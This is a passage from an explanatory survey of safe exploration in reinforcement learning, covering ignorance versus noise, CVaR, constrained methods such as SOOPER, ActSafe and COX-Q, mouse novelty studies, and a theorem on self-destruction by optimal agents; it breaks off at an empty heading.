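An agent that estimates ignorance and noise separately can receive a bonus for ignorance and a penalty for noise at the same step. Visiting a poorly known place is risky, but the agent learns from it, whereas a noisy place stays risky even after the agent has nothing left to learn there.

Vlastelica and colleagues built a planner around this split. The planner, RAZER, first appeared in 2022 and in effect scores each plan like this:

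*score = expected task reward + a × ignorance − b × noise − penalty for probable entry into a forbidden zone*

The designer chooses the weights *a* and *b* and specifies the forbidden zones.

### How RAZER plans

RAZER makes a new plan at every step. In BridgeMaze, one of its test environments, the procedure is:

1. The planner draws 128 random sequences of 30 actions.
2. Five neural networks predict where each sequence would lead. Each network gives a best guess for the next state and a variance around it. The planner follows many simulated copies of the agent through these predictions, drawing random outcomes and switching between networks along the way.
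3. To measure noise, the planner averages the variances that the networks predict at each future step, takes the square root, and adds up the results over the whole plan.
4. To measure ignorance, it follows the networks' best guesses without random draws, which keeps chance out of the estimate. At each step it measures how much the networks' outputs differ, and again takes the square root and adds up.
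5. It fits a bell curve to the positions of the simulated copies at each step and calculates how much of the curve lies in a forbidden zone. If that share exceeds a limit, the plan's score drops sharply.
6. It keeps the ten best sequences and draws new ones that resemble them. After three rounds, the agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, and planning starts again.

The forbidden-zone calculation includes both kinds of uncertainty, because a fall does the same damage whether ignorance or noise caused it. Suppose a plan would take a robot to a spot 1 metre from a drop. The variance of its predicted position is 0.09 from noise plus 0.16 from ignorance, or 0.25 in total, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The drop is two standard deviations away, so the chance of going over it is about 2.3%. With noise alone, the standard deviation would be 0.3 metres and the chance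 only about 0.04%. A robot with a limit of 1% would therefore reject this plan, but would accept it if the calculation left out ignorance. Ignorance makes the plan more attractive through the bonus, but can also rule it out through the limit.

### What RAZER achieved

In BridgeMaze, an agent has to cross lava by one of three bridges. The longest has walls, a shorter one has none, and the shortest has random gusts of side wind. Without the ignorance bonus, the planner found a route over the bridge without walls and hardly explored anything else. With the bonus, it explored much more of the maze, and it explored even more when the bonus was larger.

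Vlastelica and colleagues then tested the noise penalty using a model trained on data from a run with the bonus. A planner that considered only the average predicted outcome succeeded in 58% of 50 runs, because it sometimes tried the windy bridge. Adding the noise penalty raised success to as much as 96%. When the penalty was too large, the agent became so cautious that it moved slowly, and its reward fell.

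This is good evidence that a planner should take noise into account once it has a good model. It is weaker evidence that the split helps an agent explore safely, because both planners in the final test used data that the bonus had already helped to collect, and the exploration results measure how much of the maze the agent covered, not how often it fell into the lava.

In another test, a simulated arm had to move a box across a table while noise disturbed its grip over most of the distance. The shortest path was to lift the box and carry it straight to the target. With the noise penalty, the arm slid the box along the table and lifted it only where the noise stopped. It dropped the box in fewer than 20% of 100 runs, even with considerable noise. The planner used noisy copies of the simulator instead of learned models, so the test provides little evidence about ignorance.

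A simulated running robot did learn its model from scratch. Its movements became noisy above a certain speed, and without the penalty it accelerated past that speed, lost its balance and ended up slower. The researchers also gave it a low virtual ceiling as a forbidden zone, and it rarely touched the ceiling with the probability limit in place. A simulated four-legged robot that had to lean over a fragile object also almost always avoided touching it, but reached its target positions slightly less accurately. The four-legged robot's planner, like the arm's, had access to the simulator.

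### The ties that remain

If the robot scores each of the five places it could go by ignorance minus noise, the static screen gets 0.1 − 2.0 = −1.9, so the robot stays away from it. But the unvisited room and the unvisited ledge still tie at 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, and the mapped corridor and the familiar lava edge still tie at 0.

RAZER's forbidden zones can break these ties. If the robot's predictions are accurate and the limit on the predicted chance of harm is 5%, it could enter the room (1%) and the corridor (0%) but not the ledge (30%) or the lava edge (50%). Most of the safety therefore comes from the part of the formula that describes harm directly. That part works only if the designer has listed drops and lava as forbidden and the robot's models can locate them. The limit may also keep the robot out of safe rooms near a drop, because ignorance widens the predicted range of places where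 it might end up.

The noise penalty measures noise in everything the agent observes, on the assumption that a noisy situation is hard to control. A robot might therefore take a long detour around a flickering advertisement that has no effect on its movements. Vlastelica and colleagues acknowledge that measuring noise this way is perhaps their most questionable choice. They considered measuring uncertainty in the task's cost instead, but those measurements would become useless whenever the task changed.

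### Measuring the worst cases

Variance also doesn't distinguish unusually good returns from unusually bad ones. Suppose one action returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, while another returns 3 with probability 0.9 and 63 with probability 0.1. Both have a variance of 324, so a penalty on the variance of returns penalizes them equally, even though the rare outcome is a large loss for the first action and a large gain for the second. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, criticize variance for this and recommend looking at the bad end of the distribution instead.

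Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does so. It is the average return over a chosen worst fraction of cases. For the action that risks −50, the mean is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. In the worst 20% of cases, half of the returns are −50 and the other half are 10:

*CVaR at 20% = (0.1 × −50 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.2 = −20*

An agent that maximises the mean would choose this action over a certain return of 3, while one that maximises CVaR at 20% would take the certain 3. The second agent would value the action with the windfall the same as the certain 3, because the average of that action's worst 20% of returns is also 3.

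The fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages sets how cautious the agent is. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as the fraction approaches zero, only the worst outcome counts. The right fraction depends on how much average performance someone is willing to give up for protection, so data cannot determine it. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) discusses an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a few, and suggests that patients could decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

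CVaR is harder to learn than a mean because the agent has to estimate the distribution of returns, including its rare bad outcomes. In 1,000 attempts, the worst 1% gives only ten examples. Mahajan and Seymour also cite a proof of a trade-off between an agent's sensitivity to risk and the amount of data it needs. How the agent collects data therefore matters especially when the goal is a cautious policy.

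### Optimism on the way to caution

Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, argue that an agent learns a cautious policy faster if it is optimistic about whatever it has not tried much than if it explores cautiously. A cautious policy may depend on options that the agent has yet to discover, and pessimism could stop it from ever finding them.

Their agent estimates the distribution of returns for each action, then moves some probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one:

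*probability moved = c / √(number of tries)*

The constant *c* sets how optimistic the agent is. The agent chooses the action with the highest CVaR after this change. As it gains experience, it moves less probability, and its estimate approaches the real CVaR.

The table applies this to the action that risks −50, with *c* = 1 and a highest possible return of 20. It assumes that the agent has seen each outcome exactly as often as expected.

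| Number of tries | Probability moved | Remaining probability of −50 | Optimistic CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0 | 10 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −17 |

If the agent already knows another action that always returns 3, it will keep trying the risky one until its optimistic CVaR falls below 3. The agent switches to the cautious choice only after about 170 tries, including around 17 losses of 50.

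Keramati and colleagues tested the method in three simulations. One simulated a machine that could run through 25 stages. The best policy for CVaR at 25% was to keep the machine running until the last stage and replace it there, just before a final step with widely varying costs. To discover this, an agent has to choose 24 times in a row not to replace the machine, and one that decided by coin toss would get that far about once in 17 million attempts. The optimistic agent learned the policy quickly. In the other two simulations, of HIV and diabetes treatment, it learned faster than agents that explored with random actions.

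In the diabetes simulation, optimism even reduced harm during learning. Compared with random exploration, it cut the share of episodes in which blood sugar reached a dangerous level from 11.2% to 4.2% for one simulated patient, from 2.3% to 1.4% for another, and from 3.3% to 1.7% for a third. Keramati and colleagues attribute this to the optimistic agent finding a safe policy sooner, not to it avoiding danger along the way. They distinguish their method from safe exploration and recommend it for settings where failures are undesirable but not catastrophic.

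### Ignorance as a risk

The opposing view is that ignorance is a risk and an agent should give up some reward to avoid it. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this suits self-driving cars, which operate in a nearly deterministic environment. Most of a car's uncertainty then comes from missing information rather than chance.

Their agent considers several possible versions of the world and calculates the average return of a policy in each. It prefers policies whose averages differ little between versions. For small degrees of risk aversion, the score is approximately:

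*score = mean of the averages − (risk aversion / 2) × variance of the averages*

Suppose an unfamiliar route returns 10 on average in one version of the world and −6 in another, and both versions are equally likely. The mean is 2 and the variance is 64. With a risk aversion of 0.05, the score is about 2 − (0.05/2) × 64 = 0.4, so the agent prefers a familiar route with a certain return of 1. This score penalizes the same variance that RAZER rewards.

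The experiments showed little benefit from this aversion. In a grid world, averse agents fell about as often as neutral ones, while risk-seeking agents explored too much and performed worse. In an option-pricing task, some averse agents were too cautious. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis conclude that risk aversion reduces exploration unless the agent expects to gain much more from exploring. Their method becomes identical to a neutral one when the agent knows which version of the world is real, but an averse agent may avoid the experiences from which it could learn this.

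Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to ignorance and noise together. In their example, a taxi's direct route through a city centre is fastest on average, but heavy traffic the system did not know about occasionally combines with a run of red lights to cause a very long delay. A system that guarded against only one of these causes would underestimate the risk.

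They show that maximising CVaR is equivalent to maximising the average return against an opponent who can make bad outcomes more likely, up to a limit. For CVaR at 20%, the opponent can multiply any outcome's probability by at most 1 / 0.2 = 5. For the action that risks −50, this raises the probability of the loss from 0.1 to 0.5, and the average becomes 0.5 × −50 + 0.5 × 10 = −20, as before. When the agent is also unsure which world it is in, the opponent must split the factor of 5 between the two sources of uncertainty. It could, for example, make a city with heavy traffic twice as likely and a run of red lights within that city 2.5 times as likely.

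This method accounts for what the agent will learn during the run, which a simple penalty on ignorance does not. A cautious agent driving a taxi might test an unfamiliar road early if the result would help it avoid a long delay later. Rigter and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to cross a road network with unknown travel times. The table shows average returns over 2,000 trips, where higher is better.

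| What the planner maximised | All trips | Worst 20% | Worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| CVaR at 20% | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| CVaR at 3% | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |

The most cautious planner had by far the best return in the worst 3% of trips, but its average return was about two-fifths lower. In a betting game with unknown odds that were probably favourable, caution reduced the average return even more. The planner with a 3% level almost always finished with the 10 units it had started with, while the one that maximised the mean finished with 59 on average. The method also needed minutes of computation per trip on a small map, so it is not yet practical for large environments.

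Keramati and colleagues judge an agent mainly by the policy it eventually learns, whereas Rigter and colleagues count every loss in each run, including those during learning. Which view suits a task again depends on whether the agent can recover from its losses. A taxi with a passenger often can't recover, so aversion to ignorance makes more sense there.

### Curiosity and fear in mice

Animals face the same problem, because something new may be food or a threat. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen, Dayan and Langdon, 2025) models an earlier experiment by Akiti and colleagues, in which 26 mice explored a familiar arena with a new object near one corner. The object was harmless, but all the mice began cautiously, approaching nose first with their tails behind them and retreating soon after.

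The mice then behaved very differently from one another. Twelve "brave" mice switched to a confident approach that exposed their tails, visited intensively for a while, and then lost interest. Five "intermediate" mice also became confident but continued to visit at a steady rate. Nine "timid" mice never approached confidently but kept coming back for brief, cautious visits.

In the model, a curiosity bonus draws the mouse towards the object. The bonus runs down while the mouse investigates and slowly recovers while it stays away. The mouse weighs this bonus against the chance that a predator will detect it, which rises with the length of the visit. For example, if the chance is 0.2 in the second time step and 0.3 in the third, the chance of detection by the end of the third is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. If safe short visits lower the 0.2 to 0.05, the total for a longer visit also falls, to 1 −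 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34. The mouse can therefore move gradually from short visits to long ones.

Timid mice get stuck because they start with strong beliefs about danger and make only short visits, which give them little evidence against those beliefs. Their curiosity runs out while they are still afraid. An artificial agent with a large penalty for ignorance could get stuck in the same way. The model predicts that even timid mice would eventually become confident, but the experiment was too short to test this.

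The model also includes CVaR, and the worst-case fraction that best fits timid mice is generally smaller than the one that best fits brave mice. This doesn't show that mice use CVaR, because Shen and colleagues could explain the behaviour equally well by giving each mouse different beliefs about danger and no risk aversion. CVaR alone, with the same beliefs for every mouse, could not explain it. Pessimistic beliefs should fade with experience while risk aversion remains, so an experiment with a series of different environments might distinguish the two.

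### Separate signals for novelty and threat

Experiments on dopamine, a chemical brain cells use to signal each other, suggest that the brain handles novelty in more than one way. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, measured dopamine signals in two parts of the mouse striatum, a region involved in learning and choosing actions. New cues triggered strong signals in the tail of the striatum, but a cue triggered none in the ventral striatum until the mice had experienced it together with a reward.

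The response in the tail appears to promote caution. Shen and colleagues report that when Akiti and colleagues destroyed the dopamine neurons that connect to the tail, mice spent more time near the new object and became confident sooner. Other dopamine activity may have the opposite effect. *Reduction in the activity of VTA/SNc dopaminergic neurons underlies aging-related decline* links lower activity in two midbrain areas to a loss of novelty seeking in older mice. These findings are consistent with separate pathways for approaching and avoiding new things, but they do not establish how the brain combines the two.

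*Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) proposes using surprise as a warning. A running average of the size of recent prediction errors controls how much a fear system influences behaviour. When errors are large, the fear system makes the agent withdraw. As predictions improve, control passes to a system that has learned the consequences of each action. This system avoids actions that have already caused pain, but it has not learned to avoid hazards that have yet to cause harm, so caution can still fade too early.

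Mahajan and Seymour describe robots that keep separate value estimates for reward and punishment. Most agents combine the two into one total, so a large reward can cancel out the memory of a painful event at the same place. With separate estimates, the robot remembers the punishment however large the reward is. In maze experiments with a small wheeled robot, learning early to avoid pain helped the robot reach its goals later. Like the gentle robot hand, the robot still has to experience a harm to learn about it.

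## Exploring inside a safety limit

An agent that estimates reward and harm separately can factor its uncertainty into both estimates. In an unfamiliar place, it assumes the best about reward, which draws it in, and the worst about harm, which may keep it out.

### A limit instead of a penalty

The usual framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step. A designer might set a cost of 1 for every collision. The agent then has to solve this problem:

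*maximise expected total reward, while keeping expected total cost at or below a limit*

A penalty works differently, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose a delivery robot's usual route earns 10 points with an expected cost of 0.1, and a shortcut earns 100 points with an expected cost of 1. If the designer subtracts 50 points per unit of cost, the usual route scores 10 − 5 = 5 and the shortcut scores 100 − 50 = 50. With a cost limit of 0.2, the robot has to take the usual route however much the shortcut earns. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) keeps cost separate from reward partly so that the agent can't achieve high reward through harmful behaviour.

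The limit applies to an average, so it permits some accidents. If a collision counts as 1 and the limit is 0.2 per run, the robot may collide in one run out of five. That rate may be acceptable for collisions that scratch the paint, but not for falls down the stairs. If the designer counts a fall as 100, the same limit permits one fall in 500 runs.

Many algorithms stay within the limit only once training has finished. Safe exploration requires the agent to stay within it in every run, including the early ones. The agent doesn't yet know what its actions will lead to in those early runs, so it needs a margin of error.

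### Why the bonus and the caution don't cancel out

The agent's world model predicts a range of outcomes, which is wide where the agent has little data. Suppose it predicts that an unfamiliar route will earn between 4 and 12 points, with a safety cost between 0.05 and 0.15. An agent that is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost treats the route as worth 12 points at a cost of 0.15. If the cost limit is 0.2, the agent can take the route, but if the cost could be as high as 0.35, it has to stay away, even if the route might earn 1,000 points.

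The agent keeps its penalty for surprise separate from its reward, so the penalty doesn't partly cancel the bonus for the same surprise. The bonus has its full effect below the safety limit, but no bonus is large enough to let the agent exceed that limit.

### How SOOPER works

Wendl and colleagues built an algorithm called SOOPER on this principle. It starts with a conservative policy, which performs poorly but safely and comes from a simulator or from recordings. It also has a world model made of several neural networks, whose disagreement measures ignorance. The agent then repeats these steps:

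1. Before each action, it estimates what it would cost to take that action and then let the conservative policy finish the run. It adds a margin for ignorance at every future step:

   *pessimistic cost = sum over future steps of (predicted cost + caution weight × ignorance)*

2. It takes the action only if this estimate fits into what remains of the limit:

   *cost so far + pessimistic cost < limit*

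3. Otherwise, the conservative policy takes over for the rest of the run.
4. After the run, the agent trains its world model on the new data.
5. It then improves its exploring policy inside the world model, where ignorance earns a bonus:

   *planning reward = task reward + bonus weight × ignorance*

Suppose the limit is 10 and a robot car has already incurred a cost of 4. The model predicts that the next action, followed by the conservative policy, will cost another 3. If ignorance adds 2, the total is 9 and the car can go ahead. If ignorance adds 4, the total is 11 and the conservative policy takes over. Once the car has more data and the margin has shrunk to 2, the same action will pass. (SOOPER also discounts later costs slightly, which this example ignores.)

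Step 2 checks only whether the agent can try one action and then retreat without exceeding the safety limit. The agent can therefore go to places that the conservative policy would avoid, as long as that policy could still get it out within the limit.

In step 5, the exploring policy can try dangerous behaviour because a crash inside the model does no damage. But an imagined run ends as soon as the conservative policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid the handover whenever it can safely earn more by itself. With this feature, it needed the conservative policy less often as training went on. When Wendl and colleagues removed the feature, the agent continued to incur high costs on two tasks.

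The bonus also sends the agent to places that offer little reward. This can be worthwhile because what the agent learns there may shrink its margins elsewhere, so that better options are allowed. Researchers call this expanding the safe set, which is the set of policies the agent can show to be safe with its current knowledge.

### What the guarantee assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a high probability chosen in advance, SOOPER's expected cost stays within the limit in every run. They also prove a bound on its regret, the total reward it loses during learning compared with the best safe policy. The regret grows more slowly than the number of runs, so the average loss per run shrinks towards zero. For example, if the total loss is 100 points after 100 runs and 200 after 400, the average has fallen from 1 point per run to 0.5.

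The proof needs several assumptions:

- Similar actions in similar situations have similar results and costs, and the designer knows how quickly these can change.
- The model's uncertainty is calibrated, so the true behaviour of the environment lies within the model's margins everywhere and throughout learning.
- The conservative policy really is safe.
- Random disturbances follow a bell curve.

The smoothness assumption is hard to justify near a ledge, where one more centimetre can turn a safe stop into a fall. The assumption that disturbances follow a bell curve seems to matter less in practice. In simulation, SOOPER stayed within its limits when Wendl and colleagues added evenly distributed disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1.

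The main proof also assumes that the agent knows the cost of every situation and is unsure only about where its actions will lead. For instance, it knows that hitting a tyre is bad, but not whether braking now will prevent it. Wendl and colleagues outline an extension to unknown costs, which requires calibrated margins for the cost predictions as well.

Calibration is the hardest assumption to meet. The proof uses a type of statistical model whose error margins come from a formula, whereas the practical version of SOOPER estimates them from the disagreement among its networks. Wendl and colleagues found this disagreement reliable in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to cover the real error.

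### What SOOPER achieved

The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in robot control, navigation and car racing. They trained the conservative policies with altered physics, such as different friction or motor strength, and then let the agents learn with the true physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks. The researchers compared it with three other methods, and on each task it earned at least as much reward as any of them that stayed within the limit.

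Each cost estimate is an average over 128 runs, and each experiment was repeated five times. The results therefore show that the average cost stayed within the limit, as guaranteed, but individual runs may have exceeded it.

They also let a real remote-controlled race car learn to reach a spot behind three tyres, with a controller that acted 60 times per second. The cost of touching a tyre increased with the car's kinetic energy. The conservative policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, the car eventually earned about twice as much reward as the conservative policy, and its cost stayed within the limit throughout learning. The car also stayed within the limit when the conservative policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving instead.

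The conservative policy prevents accidents, and the exploring policy can also start as a copy of it. In a navigation task, the researchers halved the size of the goal, which made it harder to find. Agents whose exploring policy started from scratch didn't master the task within 200 runs, even when they had a conservative policy to fall back on. Another agent started with the copy but had only an emergency brake as its backup. It stayed within the safety limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

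In a pole swing-up task, a larger caution weight made the agent meet the limit more consistently but earn slightly less reward. An intermediate bonus weight worked best, because the agent failed to expand its safe set when the weight was too small and spent too much time exploring when it was too large.

### Expanding the safe region first

Earlier methods separate exploration from the task. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) define safety as the ability to recover. A state is in the safe region if the current policy will return the system to a target state, such as driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane.

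To check this, they use a Lyapunov function, which works like height in a bowl. If every step takes the system lower, it will end up at the bottom. Because the model is uncertain, the step has to go downhill even in the worst plausible case:

*predicted height after the step + margin < current height*

Suppose the current height is 5 and the predicted next height is 4.5. With a margin of 1, the worst case is 5.5, which is above 5, so the state doesn't count as safe yet. If more data reduces the margin to 0.3, the worst case falls to 4.8 and the state may join the safe region. The agent therefore takes measurements at the points in the safe region where its margin is largest, and a backup policy takes over at the boundary.

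Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to push it back upright once it leaned past a certain angle. The initial model had the wrong mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region was larger, control was much better, and the pendulum had never fallen. But the method doesn't scale to complex robots because it has to check a grid of states. With ten values per dimension, the grid has 100 points for a two-dimensional system and ten billion for a ten-dimensional one.

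*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) avoids the grid by checking whole policies. A policy is permissible if its expected cost stays within the limit under every plausible version of the world model. In the first stage, the agent ignores the task and chooses the permissible policy that leads through the most uncertain states. After a fixed number of runs, it switches to maximising the task reward, still within the limit.

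The first stage is useful because the best policy may be outside the initial safe set, and an agent that only pursues reward has no incentive to collect the data needed to expand the set to include it. On three navigation tasks where only reaching the goal earned a reward, ActSafe did far better than a version that pursued the task reward from the start, though ActSafe exceeded the cost limit once.

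On two simple balancing tasks, ActSafe used a statistical model close to the one in its safety proof and incurred no safety cost during ten runs of exploration. A version that relied on the model's average prediction, without the pessimistic margin, was unsafe. However, the pessimism made ActSafe's final reward on the pendulum task lower than that of the unsafe versions.

When the agent learned from camera images with neural networks, it first needed 200,000 steps in which safety violations didn't count. As and colleagues explain that a network with random initial weights can't keep an agent safe without prior knowledge. This warm-up was less than 5% of the data, but a physical robot would need close supervision or a padded room during it.

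Wendl and colleagues object that a two-stage agent can perform arbitrarily badly at its task during the first stage and uses computation on a policy it won't need afterwards. SOOPER combines the stages by adding the bonus to the task reward from the start. It still needs a conservative policy, which provides the prior knowledge instead of a warm-up.

### Learning without restarts

SOOPER and ActSafe both learn in separate runs and reset after each one. A drone in flight often can't reset. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) introduces SageDynX for such cases. Its constraints apply at every moment instead of on average, so a few safe minutes can't compensate for a collision.

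SageDynX looks for a plan that, under every plausible model, avoids all obstacles and ends in a region that the drone already knows to be safe. Under at least one plausible model, the plan must also pass through a state that the drone knows little about. If the drone misses that state because its model is wrong, the deviation from the plan still gives it information about the error.

After each measurement, the drone makes a new plan from wherever it is. It doesn't have to fly back to the safe region first, but it must keep a safe way back available. It stops exploring when the reward it can guarantee is close to the highest reward that still seems possible, so it doesn't waste time on places irrelevant to the task.

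In simulation, Prajapat and colleagues had a drone trace a heart shape despite aerodynamic disturbances, and a car follow a race track. Over ten repetitions of each task, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of two alternatives, one that didn't learn during the task and one that explored before starting the task. Computing a sequence of control commands for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use.

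The guarantee requires a known upper limit on random disturbances and an initial safe region where the drone can stay and move around under every plausible model. Prajapat and colleagues point out that their agent can't discover safe policies that are cut off from the ones it already knows. For example, if the only way into a safe room is along a ledge that might be dangerous, a robot will never find out that the room is safe. Any method that allows only steps already shown to be safe has this limitation.

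### When reward and cost conflict

The methods so far rely on a world model. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, which instead learns directly how much reward and cost an action leads to. It is off-policy, meaning it can reuse data from earlier versions of its policy.

COX-Q explores by shifting each action in a promising direction. While the estimated cost is below the limit, it considers only reward. Above the limit, it also tries to reduce cost, and the two aims may conflict. Suppose a car can change its throttle and how far it steers towards the next lane. Each unit of throttle adds 3 to the reward, and each unit of either adds 1 to the cost. Subtracting the cost direction from the reward direction gives:

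*(3, 0) − (1, 1) = (2, −1)*

The car would accelerate by 2 and steer away by 1, which still increases the cost by 2 − 1 = 1. COX-Q instead uses the nearest direction that doesn't increase cost or reduce reward. In this example, the car accelerates by 1.5 and steers away by 1.5, which adds 4.5 to the reward and leaves the cost unchanged.

COX-Q then limits the size of the shift. For example, if the estimated cost is 8, the cost limit is 10 and each unit of movement adds 0.5, the action can move by at most 4 units. This calculation uses the average cost estimate, and the choice of direction uses an optimistic one. Unlike SOOPER, COX-Q therefore doesn't explore more cautiously when it is more uncertain.

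Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with several methods in a driving simulator. The table includes CAL, which estimates costs conservatively but has no directed exploration, and a version of ORAC, which explores optimistically without a cost limit during training. Unsafe events are collisions and driving off the road.

| Scene | Method | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in 2,000 test runs | Test runs that ran out of time |
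|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | CAL | 1,544 | 186 | 1 |
| Overtaking | ORAC | 3,215 | 97 | 887 |
| Overtaking | COX-Q | 1,665 | 99 | 0 |
| Intersection | CAL | 739 | 23 | 1 |
| Intersection | ORAC | 3,589 | 18 | 12 |
| Intersection | COX-Q | 1,123 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | CAL | 1,675 | 36 | 17 |
| T-junction | ORAC | 3,837 | 28 | 86 |
| T-junction | COX-Q | 1,794 | 21 | 5 |

COX-Q had far fewer accidents in training than ORAC and, unlike ORAC, didn't tend to wait until time ran out. But CAL had the fewest training accidents in all three scenes. The researchers trained each method only once per scene, so small differences may be due to chance. COX-Q had more than 1,000 unsafe events per scene, so it couldn't have been trained this way on a real road.

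Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs accurate cost estimates to control costs during training, and the agent doesn't have these early on. In navigation tasks where costs were rare, the agent at first underestimated them and exceeded its limit. They identify this underestimation, not the exploration method, as the main bottleneck in these tasks. They also warn that the networks that estimate reward and cost may agree too much on unfamiliar inputs, because they learn from one another's pooled predictions.

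### The five places under a limit

A cost limit can separate the places that had the same surprise value in the earlier example of a robot with five places to go. Suppose the robot's harm estimates equal the true values, the limit is 0.2, and the robot calculates:

*pessimistic cost = estimated harm + 0.1 × ignorance*

| Place | Estimated harm | Ignorance | Pessimistic cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
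| Mapped corridor | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Static screen | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Unvisited room | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Unvisited ledge | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.45 | No |
| Familiar lava edge | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.51 | No |

Of the three places within the limit, the room has by far the highest ignorance, so the bonus sends the robot there. The lava edge stays off limits no matter how familiar it becomes, because familiarity reduces only the 0.01 that comes from ignorance. An alarm based on surprise would have stopped going off at the edge once the robot became familiar with it.

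This result depends on the harm estimates. Suppose the robot mistakes the ledge for ordinary floor and estimates its harm at 0.01. Adding the margin of 0.15 gives a pessimistic estimate of 0.16, the same as the room's, so the ledge is within the limit and just as attractive. Sooner or later the robot will go onto the ledge, where the chance of harm is 30%. The margin doesn't cover the error of 0.29, so the calibration assumption is false and the guarantee doesn't apply.

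A larger weight would keep the robot off the ledge despite the wrong estimate, but it could also stop exploration. With a weight of 0.2, the ledge scores 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.31, so the robot stays away. The room also scores 0.31, so only the corridor and the screen remain, and the robot explores nothing new. As long as the estimates for the room and the ledge are equal, no weight can let the robot into the room and still keep it off the ledge.

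The robot can escape this deadlock if it can learn about a place without entering it. Suppose a look through the doorway reduces its ignorance about the room from 1.5 to 0.9. The room's pessimistic cost falls to 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the robot can go in. A similar look at the ledge might correct the harm estimate. Methods that expand a safe set rely on this kind of inference from safe places to nearby ones, and they stop making progress if the robot can't learn anything useful from the places it can reach.

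The robot therefore needs some knowledge of harm before it explores, and a developer needs to test whether its margins are wide enough. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) argues that an agent exploring new states must already know something about their safety before it reaches them. The paper compares this to hikers, who can cross unknown terrain because they can keep their balance almost anywhere.

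Their agent first learns a safety policy in simulation, using a function from the designer that measures how close each state is to failure. This policy takes over whenever the exploring policy's next action looks too risky. The researchers tested the method on a simulated drone and a pole on a cart, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so an emergency stop doesn't help. The agent made far fewer mistakes than it did with ordinary exploration, but it still made some. The method also assumes that the same physics applies everywhere, so a robot that learned to balance on dry floors could still fall on a wet one.

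## Handing unfamiliar situations to a mentor

An agent that doesn't know what is dangerous can ask someone who does. The theoretical case for asking starts with the risk of finding everything out alone. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment will eventually, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so.

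### Why a perfect learner destroys itself

Cohen and colleagues consider an agent whose environment never resets. They measure its performance by its value, which is its expected future reward on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

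This requirement is weak because both values are calculated from the agent's current situation. A robot lying broken at the bottom of a staircase counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

Destruction is accessible to an agent if the agent keeps meeting recognisable situations in which some fixed plan would have at least a minimum chance of causing it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated once destruction is no longer accessible to it. The term suits a car, which could drive very little if it could no longer reach any wall, river or oncoming traffic, but it would be odd for a chess program, which could never destroy itself.

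The theorem also assumes that the agent can't get near-maximal reward forever (the "No Heaven" assumption). The main step in the proof is a lemma that the agent must try everything:

1. Suppose a robot tries some plan, such as driving off a ledge, only a limited number of times, although it keeps having the opportunity.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the robot tries the plan once more. After that, the second world gives maximal reward forever. This world is also computable, so the robot must become optimal there too.
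3. The robot never makes the extra attempt, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second world, the best possible value is 1 whenever the robot is one action away from completing the extra attempt. The robot's own value stays below 1, because of the No Heaven assumption. The gap never closes, so the robot isn't asymptotically optimal.

An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to repeat every plan forever, in every situation that keeps recurring. If driving off the ledge has a 1% chance of destroying the robot each time, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. The robot can avoid eventual destruction only if it stops getting opportunities to drive off the ledge. A weaker kind of optimality, which requires only the average gap to shrink, leads to almost the same result.

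One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

### What the theorem does not cover

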